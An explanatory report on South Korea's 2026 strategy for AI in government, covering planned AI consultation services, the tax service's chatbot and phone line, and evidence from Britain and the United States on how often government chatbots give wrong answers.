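# South Korea's 2026 strategy for AI in government and public services

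## What did the government announce in August 2026, and where did the plan come from?

"AI democratic government" is the South Korean government's name for a government that uses artificial intelligence (AI) in public services, in policy participation and in its own work, with citizens as the real decision-makers. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety (행정안전부, "the ministry" from here on), which runs the country's digital government, wrote the strategy for reaching that goal. The strategy's official title translates as "Strategy for Realising the World's Best AI Democratic Government". The minister, Yoon Ho-jung, reported it to the cabinet on 25 August 2026. President Lee Jae-myung chaired the meeting at the Blue House, the presidential office in Seoul, according to the Electronic Times newspaper article *국민주권, AI로 구현… 'AI민주정부' 실현 본격화* (최, 2026).

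The ministry's report is a policy plan, not a law. The National Assembly did not vote on it, it gives citizens no legal claim to a service, and a later minister can drop a commitment or move a date. The money has to come through the annual budget. On 2 September the ministry proposed 1.4696 trillion won for AI democratic government in 2027, 16.1% more than in the original 2026 budget, according to 강 (2026), *행안부, 내년 AI 민주정부에 1.47조 투입…클라우드 전환도 확대*, also in the Electronic Times. That proposal needed the Assembly's consent. New legal rights and duties need their own bills, and the ministry plans at least one, a framework act on citizen participation, which appears in its work report for 2026 (행정안전부, 2026), a set of slides with figures up to the end of July.

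### Three aims from the Gettysburg Address

The ministry grouped its commitments under three aims: a government kind to the people, a government that works with the people, and a capable government of the people. According to 김 (2026), in the HuffPost Korea article *'메가 프로젝트' '모두의 AI' 이어 'AI 민주정부'도 등장*, these aims put the idea of popular sovereignty in Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address into the language of the AI age. Lincoln ended that 1863 speech with the hope that "government of the people, by the people, for the people" would not perish.

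Kindness corresponds to Lincoln's "for the people", and the third aim keeps "of the people" unchanged. But "by the people" has become "with the people", which is weaker because people who work with a government can advise it without deciding anything.

In practice, kindness means telling people about services before they ask. At present people have to find out which service they need and then apply for it, but the ministry wants to identify the service first and tell them about it, according to 박 (2026), in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*, a detailed account of the cabinet report from the regional broadcaster KNN. An AI consultation service is to answer questions at any hour about welfare, safety, tax, agriculture, and food and drugs. An assistant called the AI Citizen Secretary is to guide people to public services through a single channel. It will combine Government24, the national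 website and app for certificates and applications, with the existing Citizen Secretary and a benefits notifier.

For the second aim, the ministry will build Everyone's Plaza, an online platform for citizens' policy ideas. AI will sort and summarise the ideas, compare them with similar policies and help develop them into policies or projects. The third aim concerns officials, who will get On-AI, a work system with built-in AI for legal review and draft reports, and an AI Government Lab, where they can build their own tools and share them with other offices. The ministry also wants basic AI training for every civil servant. The HuffPost Korea article also mentions two projects closer to daily life, AI care devices for older people and forecasts of how wildfires will spread.

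A service that answers questions in ordinary language usually uses a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce such answers. A language model can write a fluent reply without looking anything up, and the reply may contain hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, such as a filing deadline that appears in no law. Developers therefore often add retrieval, in which software finds passages in approved documents, such as a tax guide, and gives them to the model to base its answer on. Retrieval makes hallucinations less likely, but they can still occur because the search can return the wrong passage or the model can misstate what a passage says.

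### The commitments

The table gives the main commitments and their status in August 2026. "Announced" means the ministry had promised something that its intended users could not yet use. The 2027 start date for AI consultation comes from 강 (2026), in *내년부터 세금·돌봄도 AI 상담…‘AI 정부’ 뭐가 달라지나 [강 기자의 세종실록]*, an explainer in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun. The pilot date for AI Government24, a conversational version of the national website, comes from 최 (2026), in *등본 줘” 말 한마디면 끝…대화만으로 민원 해결하는 'AI 에이전트' 도입*, a June article in the Electronic Times. The other dates come from the KNN account and the ministry's work report.

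| Commitment | Date | Responsible body | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consultation in the five fields | From 2027 | The ministry | Announced |
| AI Citizen Secretary as a single channel | From 2027 | The ministry | Announced; an earlier service of the same name is running |
| AI Government24 | Since 9 March 2026; certificates by voice around the end of 2026 | The ministry | Pilot; certificates by voice announced |
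| Automatic application for benefits when a person qualifies | Pilot by December 2026 | The ministry | Announced |
| Disaster and safety information in 22 languages through one service, National Safety 24 | Location-based service in December 2026 | The ministry | Announced |
| Everyone's Plaza | No date reported | The ministry | Announced |
| On-AI in 47 central government agencies | By December 2026 | The ministry | Rollout under way |
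| AI Government Lab | No date reported | The ministry | Announced |
| 20,000 AI specialists in the civil service | By 2030 | The ministry | Announced |
| Ethics standard for public-sector AI | No date reported | The ministry | Draft written |
| Public AI impact assessment | No date reported | The ministry | Announced |

The plan is more complex than the table suggests. The same body is behind every row, but tax, farming, and food and drugs belong to other parts of the government. Neither 박 at KNN nor 김 at HuffPost Korea says which office will run consultation in each field or be responsible for its mistakes.

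Two of the services are already in use. AI Government24 drew a cumulative 28.48 million users in roughly its first three months, by the ministry's count in June, though that figure may include the same person more than once. According to the work report by the Ministry of the Interior and Safety (행정안전부), the service covers 10,080 kinds of civil service request, and 89.8% of reactions to the existing AI Citizen Secretary were positive. The 89.8% figure measures user satisfaction rather than the accuracy of the answers.

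Yoon said the core of the plan was popular sovereignty, with citizens as the true owners of government, rather than the adoption of technology. But most of the items listed concern the delivery of services or the work of officials. Only Everyone's Plaza offers citizens a way to take part in policy decisions, and it has no reported date.

### How the plan took shape

South Korea put its administration online early, and raters place its public digital services among the best in the world, but users have been less impressed. DigitalToday, a technology news site, describes the services as less intuitive and harder to use than private ones. The new assistants are partly a response to that complaint, since people can ask a question in plain words without knowing which menu contains the form they need.

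The previous administration, under President Yoon Suk-yeol, completed its plan for a "digital platform government" in April 2023, and the plan already included AI and data. In a review of that year's work, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety (행정안전부) listed 105 kinds of personal record that people could ask one office to send to another, and six public services that it had opened to private websites and apps. The ministry also reported that South Korea had ranked first in the OECD's digital government assessment for the second time in a row.

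Much of the 2026 strategy continues this work under a new name, though the ministry sees it as a bigger change. Hwang Kyu-cheol, who heads the ministry's AI government office, told a meeting at Yonsei University on 22 September 2026 that government innovation was moving beyond digital transformation to transformation by AI. The redesign he described covers public data, legislation and information systems as well as services, according to 강 (2026), in *[정보통신 미래모임] “행정 전면 AI로 재설계”…'AI 민주정부' 속도*.

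The name "AI Democratic Government" goes back to Yoon Ho-jung's first days as minister. It appeared in the subheading of Financial News' *Mobilizing All Government Capabilities to Speed Up Disaster Recovery* (2025), a report on Yoon's inaugural address of July 2025. Yoon also raised the idea at a first press conference. A columnist welcomed the idea in Asiae's *[Policy Pulse] Four Key Issues on the Path to an AI Government*, but warned that the institutional framework was inadequate and that systems and philosophy had to keep pace with the technology.

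On 13 August 2025 the new government published 123 national policy tasks. *디지털에서 AI로, 다시 살펴볼 보완점*, by 정, a researcher at the Korea Institute of Public Administration, counts 29 that concerned innovation and the economy, including AI. Task 24 is "realising the world's best AI democratic government", which is almost word for word the title of the strategy a year later.

*AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*, an overview of government AI programmes by 김 of Korea University (2026), places task 24 in that list under the ministry and the four AI tasks before it, numbers 20 to 23, under the Ministry of Science and ICT. Those four include the groundwork for AI for All, a free AI service for the general public. It is separate from the August strategy and due to launch on 15 December 2026, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). This split probably explains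 why the country will soon have two government assistants that can both help with public services.

In September 2025 the ministry named the same goal in its budget proposal for 2026. The proposal totaled 76.4426 trillion won, but 69.3459 trillion of that was tax revenue for local governments, according to Asiae's *Interior Ministry Sets 2026 Budget at 76.44 Trillion Won*. In December the ministry presented a government innovation strategy that combined full-scale adoption of AI with wider citizen participation, as the August 2026 plan also did. To carry out the strategy, it planned a council of ministries and local governments and a committee of academics and practitioners, according to Asiae's *Government Innovation Strategy Announced*.

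The national AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 came next. The National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across the government, drafted it over three months and about a hundred meetings. The public sector's move to AI is one of the plan's twelve fields (국가인공지능전략위원회, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, 2026). The cabinet heard a report on the plan on 10 February 2026, and the committee then approved a revised version, according to Lee's *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three* in DigitalToday. At the same meeting, the committee approved a direction for redesigning how the state manages its information systems. The plan approved on 25 February contained 99 tasks for ministries and 326 policy recommendations, according to Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026).

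By June the government was supporting task 24 by managing 30 core tasks across ministries and paying for 12 starter projects in central and local government. A support centre for public-sector AI projects had opened in April, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 공공AI 박람회] 〈중〉 AI 민주정부, 청사진을 넘어 현장으로*. The August report therefore included much work that was already in progress.

### Was the plan too abstract?

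A draft of the strategy came before ministers on 9 July 2026, at the first policy coordination meeting that Prime Minister Han Seong-sook chaired. In *'국민만을 위해' '따뜻한 포용 행정'…추상적 문구 난무한 국가정책조정회의*, 정 (2026), a reporter for the news site iNews24, complained that the government had put forward only abstract phrases in setting out a direction for AI democratic government. The headline quotes two of the phrases, which translate as "only for the people" and "warm, inclusive administration".

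That judgement of the language was fair, since nobody could show that a government had failed to be warm. But the same meeting also produced commitments that people can check. 안 (2026) reported two of them in the Electronic Times that day, in *이재명 정부 2년차, “손에 잡히는 성과” 속도전…연말까지 47개 중앙기관에 '온-AI' 도입*. The government committed to introducing On-AI in 47 central agencies by the end of the year and to releasing 100 core public datasets.

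By 25 August the complaint was weaker still, because the ministry had given more detail. It had named five fields for AI consultation and given examples of questions the systems should handle, such as the conditions for a tax deduction or how to treat a crop pest. It had also said that the single assistant would start in 2027 and promised safety information in 22 languages. The press accounts mention only gradual training for the 20,000 specialists, but the ministry's work report gives a deadline of 2030. In January 2027, people with access to the 47 agencies will be able to check whether On-AI has arrived.

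The plan is still vague about results. 박 and 김 report how many agencies will have a system and how many officials will be trained, but no targets for the share of answers that are correct, the number of people who receive a benefit they had been missing, or the number of citizens' proposals that become policy. The work report contains no such targets either. The ministry could therefore meet every deadline in the table with services that work badly. The platform for citizens' proposals, the ethics standard and the impact assessment have no dates, and these are the items for which a sceptic would most want them. The impact assessment is to check how a government AI system could affect people's rights, safety and privacy.

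### Korea's starting point

The OECD examined South Korea's public-sector AI in its *Digital Government Review of Korea*, written before the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, took effect in January 2026. One chapter, *Leveraging AI for government transformation*, covers how the government uses AI to become more productive, responsive and accountable. South Korea scores high on government AI maturity, a component of the OECD's Digital Government Index, but the score predates both the August strategy and the AI Government24 pilot.

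The OECD attributes the high score to well-developed strategic governance, frameworks for trustworthy AI and digital infrastructure. These prepare a government to use AI, but a country can have all of them and still run a chatbot that gives people the wrong deadline. The reviewers also found measurable benefits in actual use from tools for labour inspectors, assistance for patent examiners and systems that predict floods. These systems either support trained staff or forecast physical events, so the findings are encouraging for On-AI and the wildfire forecasts. They are weaker evidence for AI consultation, where members of the public get answers directly and may have no way to check them.

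The reviewers also found that Korean agencies made little use of AI in public procurement, or in public integrity work, where it could help identify fraud and strengthen accountability. None of the commitments in the press accounts of 25 August addresses either area.

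## How will AI consultation work in the five fields?

The ministry has promised AI consultation in five fields from 2027, but progress so far varies widely among them. The National Tax Service put AI on its telephone lines in 2024 and opened a chatbot based on a language model in 2026. The agencies in the other fields are mostly still planning.

### What people will be able to ask

In the KNN account, 박 lists the subjects as care services, paying tax, the symptoms and prevention of infectious disease, and diet. The system is to analyse tax questions and explain the conditions for deductions, the filing deadlines and the reliefs. Farmers are to get answers about crop pests and diseases, growing methods and farm policy.

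박 does not say which field covers infectious disease. Safety seems most likely, because each of the other subjects fits one of the remaining fields, but it could also be welfare, since the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency is under the Ministry of Health and Welfare. People who are ill should not have to guess which field to choose, so the ministry will need either clear labels or one entrance for all five fields.

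The press accounts do not name the offices that will answer inquiries, so the table lists the body already in charge of each subject, though a different body may run the service.

| Field | Questions | Body in charge of the subject | Forerunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Care services | Ministry of Health and Welfare | No national one reported; Busan plans a local chatbot |
| Safety | Disasters and, probably, infectious disease | The ministry; Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency | National Safety 24, an information service |
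| Tax | Deductions, deadlines, reliefs | National Tax Service | AI phone consultation since May 2024; chatbot pilot since May 2026 |
| Agriculture | Pests, growing methods, farm policy | Ministry of Agriculture, Food and Rural Affairs; Rural Development Administration | A price platform for shoppers, with tests due in late 2026 |
| Food and drugs | Diet; possibly medicines | Ministry of Food and Drug Safety | A product safety app, due in 2027 |

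### The tax service's phone line

Every May, the self-employed and people with several sources of income file South Korea's comprehensive income tax returns, and many of them phone the National Tax Consultation Center. In May 2023 the centre had 250 consultants for about 2.12 million calls, so only 26% got through. A year later the tax service added software that could talk with 1,000 callers at once. When every consultant was busy, a recorded message offered the caller an AI consultant.

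The share of calls that got through rose to 98%, according to Asia Business Daily's *"AI Provides Tax Consultation"... Simultaneous Phone Support for 1,250 People*. Calls fell by 32%, to 1.45 million, because people no longer had to keep redialling. AI handled 74% of the 1.41 million consultations that followed.

This was a big improvement for people who had been unable to reach anyone. But the 98% counts calls that connected, including any callers who got a wrong answer. The newspaper doesn't report the share of correct answers or a satisfaction score. Its figures also imply that fewer people spoke to a human, roughly 370,000 in May 2024 compared with 550,000 a year earlier. That is surprising if the software only took calls that the consultants were too busy to answer. Perhaps the consultants had longer conversations once the software handled the quick questions, or some callers who wanted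 a person accepted the software to avoid waiting.

The tax service put the software's cost at about 400 million won, compared with at least 8 billion won for 1,000 more consultants. The second figure works out to at least 8 million won per consultant, presumably for the filing season alone. The comparison slightly overstates the savings, because an agency with 250 consultants was unlikely to hire 1,000 more.

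The 2024 system used prewritten answers rather than generating them with a language model. Staff grouped similar questions from past consultations, chose 3,000 of them and attached an answer to each. When the system could not answer a question, consultants and other staff added the missing answer by hand. The tax service had been preparing a language model under a Ministry of Science and ICT pilot programme, but it was about three years away, and the commissioner at the time wanted something faster and more accurate.

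Kim Jae-seok, who led technical support for the project, told Asia Business Daily that generative AI, which composes new text, answers more broadly and flexibly, but that it is hard to trace the cause of a wrong answer quickly. With a script, staff can find the faulty entry and correct it, but callers whose problems fall outside the 3,000 questions get little help.

### From scripts to a language model

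On 1 May 2026, South Korea's tax service began piloting a generative chatbot on its online tax portal, Hometax, and the portal's mobile app. The chatbot covers comprehensive income tax and the tax credits for low earners and for families with children. Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Income Tax and Tax Credits Now Supported by 'AI Chatbot'* (2026) reports that an earlier version covered value-added tax and the year-end adjustment of employees' tax. The accounting firm Crowe's *AI-powered Hometax chatbot* (2026) instead dates the addition of value-added tax to 1 July.

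The tax service reported that users of the earlier version had increased by 20%, from 43,027 in April 2025 to 51,670 in 2026. Over the same period, the average number of questions per user fell from 2.6 to 1.9, so the total number of questions fell by about 12% even though more people used the chatbot. Users could have asked fewer questions because the first answers were better or because poor answers made them give up. Asking users whether the chatbot solved their problem would distinguish the two.

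Some critics think the pilot is better at explaining the law than at helping people apply it. Bizhankook's *Convenient Tax Payment, Fair Collection*, a July 2026 report, mentions complaints that the chatbot does not yet handle taxpayers' practical questions well, such as whether an expense is deductible or what to do about a missing receipt. A small trader might otherwise pay an accountant to answer these questions. If the chatbot gets something wrong, the taxpayer is still responsible for the return.

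Another difficulty is that the ministry has promised AI consultation on tax from 2027, but the tax service plans to offer the full version later. Its commissioner said in November 2025 that full consultation with generative AI would start in 2028, at the level of a tax professional, according to Financial News' *NTS Commissioner Im Gwang-hyeon* (2025). The service still has to complete a feasibility study, which began in April 2026 and was to take about six months, and then a detailed development plan.

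In 2027, people will probably get an extension of the present chatbot and phone line. 손 reported in the Electronic Times in June 2026 that the Ministry of Finance and Economy had listed the chatbot among the policies due to take effect in the second half of that year. The tax service also planned to offer generative AI phone consultation before the end of 2026. Advice that draws on a person's own tax records is to come later.

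Consultation may eventually merge with filing, since many people ask questions only because they have a form to fill in. The tax service already helps fill in returns for taxpayers with simple affairs. Its deputy commissioner, Park Hae-young, wrote in the Electronic Times in September 2026 that it wants to extend this help to traders with somewhat more complicated returns. They would upload receipts, software would read the items and the type of business, and AI would draft the return. The tax service was still testing whether the technology works well enough.

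### Welfare, safety, farming and food

Much less information is available about the other four fields. The clearest welfare example comes from the city of Busan, whose 2026 plan for AI administration includes a chatbot that gives information on welfare and care around the clock, and AI sensors to monitor safety in residential facilities for disabled people. A city can list its own care services, but a national system would need to collect such lists from every local government and keep them up to date.

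In safety, National Safety 24 is to send some information before users ask for it. According to 박, AI will analyse the disaster situation a user is in and send weather warnings and information on dangers. This is useful in a flood, when few people would stop to type a question. But if the system fails to send a warning, the user has no wrong answer to notice or complain about.

The farming project furthest along is a platform for shoppers rather than farmers. It will provide information on farm produce and suggest alternatives when a shortage pushes up the price of a product, according to Lokmat Times' *S. Korean gov't to launch AI-powered platform for farm products in 2026*. The platform and tax consultation are among ten AI projects for daily life that the government began to carry out in earnest in June 2026, the business newspaper Edaily reported. Comparing prices does not help a farmer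 whose cabbages have brown spots. The farmer may need to send a photograph, and the right treatment can depend on the variety, the weather and which pesticides the law allows on the crop.

For food and drugs, Lokmat Times describes an app, due in 2027, that will show ingredients and safety information for food, medicines, medical devices and cosmetics. It will also offer licensing information, legal guidance and consultation support, some of which sounds more useful to manufacturers than to patients. Software can look up the ingredients of a cold remedy fairly safely, but whether a particular person can take it with their blood pressure tablets is a medical question, and 박 mentions only diet as a consultation topic in this field. The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety would have to decide where to draw the line between product information and medical advice before the service opens.

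Tax consultation is probably the easiest of the five to automate. The rules come from national law and change on a known timetable, and the tax service had years of recorded consultations to build its question list from. Success there is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that AI can give good advice on crop disease or medicines.

### One tax question, step by step

Suppose a freelance designer asks the tax service late in the evening of 1 June 2026 whether she can still file her income tax after midnight. The filing period normally ends on 31 May, but that was a Sunday, so the deadline moved to 1 June. Hometax stayed open until 1 a.m. on most nights in May. On 1 June it closed at midnight, according to *’25년 귀속 종합소득세 신고 안내 사항*, a filing notice from KACPTA, the tax accountants' association. She therefore cannot file after midnight, but a system that uses the usual May hours will tell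 her she has until 1 a.m.

1. The system receives the question. The tax service has confirmed that people can type questions into Hometax or its mobile app. On the phone, speech recognition software would normally turn the caller's words into text first, and a mistake at this stage, such as a misheard date, affects everything after it. The tax service has announced generative phone consultation without describing its parts.

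2. The system works out what she wants. In the 2024 phone service this meant matching a call to one of the 3,000 prepared questions, which the tax service has confirmed. A language model can handle looser wording. The usual practice is to have it extract the essentials, here the kind of tax, the date and the fact that she is asking about opening hours. It may also ask a question back if something is missing.

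3. Software looks for the rules. The tax service has confirmed that the chatbot's answers rest on filing manuals and consultation cases that its staff have verified, and that it regularly adds changes in the law. Bizhankook reports that the blueprint for the later system uses retrieval together with small language models built for tax work. In a typical retrieval system, software converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and selects the closest passages. The passage on May hours and the exception for 1 June are both close to the designer's question. If the software picks only the first, the model has no way of knowing about the second.

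4. The language model writes an answer from those passages. The tax service has confirmed that the chatbot generates its replies. A link to the source would let the designer check the hours herself, and Japan's National Tax Agency intends to show one. Japan's Digital Agency described the plan in January 2026 as a chatbot that summarises pages from the tax agency's website and gives the link. The Korean press accounts do not mention links.

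5. Something checks the answer. The tax service says it has safeguards against inaccurate answers and against questions unrelated to tax, but the reports do not explain how they work. Developers often use a second program to compare each date and amount in the draft with the retrieved passages, and to block a reply that the passages do not support. That would catch an invented closing time. It would not catch one o'clock, which appears in a genuine document. The tax service has also confirmed that it monitors the chatbot for hallucinations and outdated information, which helps later users more than the designer.

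6. A person takes over if needed. For the phone line, the tax service plans to leave simple questions to AI and complex ones to staff, according to Bizhankook. What would trigger the transfer is not public. Common triggers are a request for a person, a failed search, or a subject on a list that AI must not handle. At a quarter to midnight there may be nobody to transfer the call to, since the ministry has promised AI at all hours but has not announced night shifts for consultants.

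The designer's question is simple for tax law, but the answer still depends on one line of exceptions in a notice. Testers could collect several hundred cases like this, where the general rule and the exception give different answers, and test the AI on them before each filing season.

### Foreign callers and a shared telephone hub

Some call centres, such as Danuri, already have staff working through the night. Danuri serves multicultural families, many of which include a migrant spouse, in 13 languages. It provides emergency support for victims of violence, family counselling and general information, and handles about 230,000 consultations a year. In April 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose it from 39 requests by 15 agencies as one of ten priority projects for advice on adopting AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Solving On-Site Challenges with AI"... Science Ministry Launches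 Government-Wide AX Consulting*.

The plan for Danuri is to add live translation and subtitles, sort consultations by type automatically and give counsellors an AI adviser. Asia Business Daily reported that callers have been asking for languages the centre does not offer, including Arabic and Spanish. Translation software could provide these sooner than the centre could recruit counsellors who speak them. That seems a clear gain for someone asking about opening hours. But if a woman is describing violence at home, help could come too late because of a mistranslated sentence, and she may not want to speak through a machine at all. The centre would therefore do well to start with general enquiries.

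The second project on the list is a telephone consultation hub for the whole government, run by the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, which handles public complaints about government. The hub could be very important to the five fields, because a caller asking about a care allowance and its effect on their tax needs two agencies. The reports give no design, call volumes or opening date. Both projects were at the advice stage in April, with technical trials to follow for the promising ones. A third project, from the Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service, would help people find nearby hospitals and pharmacies.

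### What it means for call-centre staff

Danuri counsellors who met two vice ministers in April said AI could lighten their work at night and on holidays, when few staff are on duty, and make advice more accurate when a call involves complicated law. Elsha, a counsellor who is herself a migrant, said that visa and legal questions take a long time to look up and that recording each call by type is a chore.

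Those views deserve some weight because the staff do the job and name specific tasks. But they were speaking to visiting vice ministers at the launch of an AI programme, and neither of the newspaper's accounts quotes a union or anyone worried about losing work. Danuri's counsellors also have skills in languages and family crises that are hard to replace, so they have less reason to worry than staff who mostly answer routine questions.

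The best evidence on that point comes from the tax service. If it still had 250 consultants in May 2024, the average consultant took about 1,470 calls that month, down from about 2,200 a year earlier. Managers could use the drop in calls to give each caller more time or to employ fewer people. Yoon So-young, who worked on the project, said that AI would let staff in tax offices concentrate on more complex tasks. That may make the job more interesting, but it also removes the easy calls that give consultants a rest between difficult ones. Consultants also had the new task of helping to write the answers that the software had been missing.

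National estimates give only a rough idea of the scale. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, generative AI could automate the work of 9.8% of employed people in South Korea and assist another 15.9%. Call-centre workers are probably much closer to the first group than the second, because their work consists largely of answering questions in words. These figures describe what the technology could do, but the government has published no staffing plan showing what it intends for the five fields.

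### Access by phone and for older people

A phone line is the most obvious way to reach people who struggle with apps, and the tax service's 2024 system needed only a phone call. People can also file some returns through an automated phone line, which ran until midnight during the 2026 filing season. The tax service first sends filing notices to mobile phones through Kakao, Naver and the telephone company KT. It then mails a paper notice to anyone the message did not reach, and to people with a pre-filled return who have not opened the message.

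Japan's experience suggests that phone access will matter for years. Its tax agency already has a scripted chatbot but still takes about 5.81 million phone consultations a year, and Digital Agency officials concluded that the attempt to move callers to digital services had not gone well. If South Korean callers behave the same way, the quality of the voice service will matter more than the quality of the chatbot, particularly for older people.

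Other services are adding voice too, including the version of the AI Citizen Secretary in Kakao's app. Seoul Shinmun described speech in August 2026 as easier for people who are less comfortable with digital services, though they still need a smartphone and the app. Speech doesn't help deaf callers, who need text or sign language, and a long spoken answer full of dates and conditions is hard for anyone to remember. Neither 박 at KNN nor 김 at HuffPost Korea mentions any arrangements for sign language, screen readers or callers with speech impairments.

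Some people will still get the best help from an official in an office. The ministry plans to pilot "complaint managers" in 22 cities, counties and districts, according to DigitalToday. These officials would follow a complicated request from the first visit until it is settled. Each area is to have two to five of them, in fields such as welfare, construction and the environment.

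## How often do government chatbots give wrong answers, and who bears the cost?

The most thorough public test of a government chatbot comes from Britain, where assessors rated 90% of the chatbot's answers accurate. South Korea's tax service has published how many people use its chatbot and AI phone line, but not how often the answers are right. If a wrong answer costs someone money in South Korea, that person will usually bear the loss under existing law.

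### The British trials

GOV.UK Chat answers questions by retrieving official guidance from GOV.UK, the British government's website. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, built a prototype in 2023 and invited 1,000 people to try it, as it described in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Nearly 70% of users found the prototype useful, but accuracy was a problem.

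Two larger pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked a version inside the GOV.UK app 2,670 questions in four weeks. The accuracy score rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% at the latest, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Subject experts and automated tools marked an answer accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance, so many of the "inaccurate" answers covered only part of the question.

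The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 people who ask such a question get an accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none.

In a follow-up survey, 73% of app users called the tool useful and 64% were satisfied. The expert grading deserves much more weight, because the survey had only 45 responses and people who have just asked about a rule are unlikely to know whether the answer was correct.

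The Government Digital Service opened the chatbot to GOV.UK app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity, to watch how people used it (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). The public launch followed in May, when the app had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026).

An outside test that month found lower accuracy than the official 90%, though it used far fewer questions and covered only tax. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that helps people who cannot afford tax advice, asked the chatbot a range of common questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when the testers asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the chatbot said no. British law generally treats such a gift as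 a sale at market value, so the giver could face a large tax bill.

The two results are compatible because an average across all topics can hide a low score on one topic. Tax is a likely candidate because so many of its rules depend on the taxpayer's circumstances. The Korean ministry would therefore need a separate score for each of the five fields.

### New York and the American tax agency

New York City's chatbot for business owners is the best-known failure. Reporters at two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in 2024 and found that it told businesses to break the law. The test is old and the reporters were looking for failures, so it is weak evidence of how often current systems go wrong. The case is better evidence about management, since officials kept the chatbot running despite specific reports of illegal advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI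 Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor of New York City in January 2026, decided that month to end the city's AI chatbot, which he said cost around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the administration had not yet set a date for taking it down. Mamdani had called the chatbot "functionally unusable", according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (July 2026).

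The debt collection arm of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run a chatbot with prewritten answers since 2021, alongside live chat with staff. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the agency had never assessed the accuracy of either. It also identified 29 chatbot responses that gave too little information or failed to recognise what the user had typed, and 44 keywords or questions that caused the same problems.

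Even the usage figures were unreliable. One report listed a single employee as handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allows three. IRS officials had nevertheless credited chatbots with reducing phone calls, and made live chat permanent in June 2025. The Korean tax service also reports a fall in calls for its AI phone line, but a fall in calls is not evidence that the answers are right.

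### What is known about Korean chatbots

No Korean government chatbot seems to have a public accuracy trial comparable to the British one. *HomeTax comprehensive income tax chatbot demonstration*, published on Apolitical, a website for public servants, describes an earlier Korean project to replace a scripted tax chatbot of limited accuracy. Developers trained a retrieval-based model on the text of the law and 16,471 income tax scenarios held by the tax service. Scenarios like these could also make a good accuracy test if the developers had never seen them, since a model can do well on familiar cases and still fail on new ones.

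Official guidance can mislead people even without a chatbot. In May 2025, the tax portal Hometax failed to identify some people who had to file a return because of their interest and dividends. Anyone who relied on it and did not file risked substantial extra tax, according to Financial News' *HomeTax Misses Comprehensive Financial Income Taxation Targets* (2025). The tax service suspected that a securities firm was at fault. An AI adviser that draws on the same records would repeat the mistake.

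### Why retrieval still produces errors

Some errors come from outdated documents. *Korean Tax Update* (2026), by the accounting firm Samil PwC, lists four amendments to Korean tax and customs rules between 15 June and 1 July 2026. If the old text stays in a chatbot's document collection, the chatbot can quote it accurately and still give a wrong answer. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by Britain's Government Digital Service, explains that the developers filter documents by metadata such as type and date and rank current and authoritative pages higher, but someone still has to notice that a rule has changed and update the page.

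The search can also pick the wrong passage, such as the usual May filing hours instead of the exception for 1 June. Developers split long pages into sections before the search, which can separate a rule from a condition further down the page. GOV.UK Chat keeps each section's headings attached to reduce this problem. The wrong answer about the sister's house may have come from such a mix-up with the rule for British spouses, who can usually give each other property without an immediate capital gains tax bill. LITRG did not trace the cause.

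A third source of error is missing personal information. LITRG's testers told the chatbot that they had a pension of £33,000 and asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment, a heating benefit. The chatbot answered "No". But repayment depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so someone who also had £3,000 of rental income would have to repay it. The reply suggested checking the threshold, but only further down, where a hurried reader might miss it. It would have been better to ask "Do you have any other income?" first. The British team had already designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions when a query is ambiguous, but this query was clear and only lacked information.

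Too much context can also cause wrong answers. GOV.UK Chat uses earlier messages to interpret new ones. The official guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), advises people to get more accurate answers by clearing the conversation before changing the subject, but few users will think to do so. A parent who has asked about childcare for a disabled son and then asks about "my allowance" could get the rule for the son instead.

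Finally, the documents may contain no answer, and the model may guess. The British developers prefer a partial answer that states its limits, or no answer, and they run a second check on each reply before the user sees it. But every refusal sends someone back to the website or the phone. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, also recommends defining a system's limits and having it state that it can be wrong. The institute has released its questions and code for testing language models on British government information, and Korean agencies could build an equivalent.

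### How much models differ in guessing

The choice of language model affects how often a system guesses. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with 6,000 questions that models must answer from memory, on 42 topics including law, health and business. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which measures both a model's factual knowledge and how often it guesses when it lacks the answer.

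Artificial Analysis calculates a model's "hallucination rate" by dividing its wrong answers by the total of its wrong answers, partial answers and refusals, leaving out the questions it gets right. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% at its maximum effort setting, the firm reported in November in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

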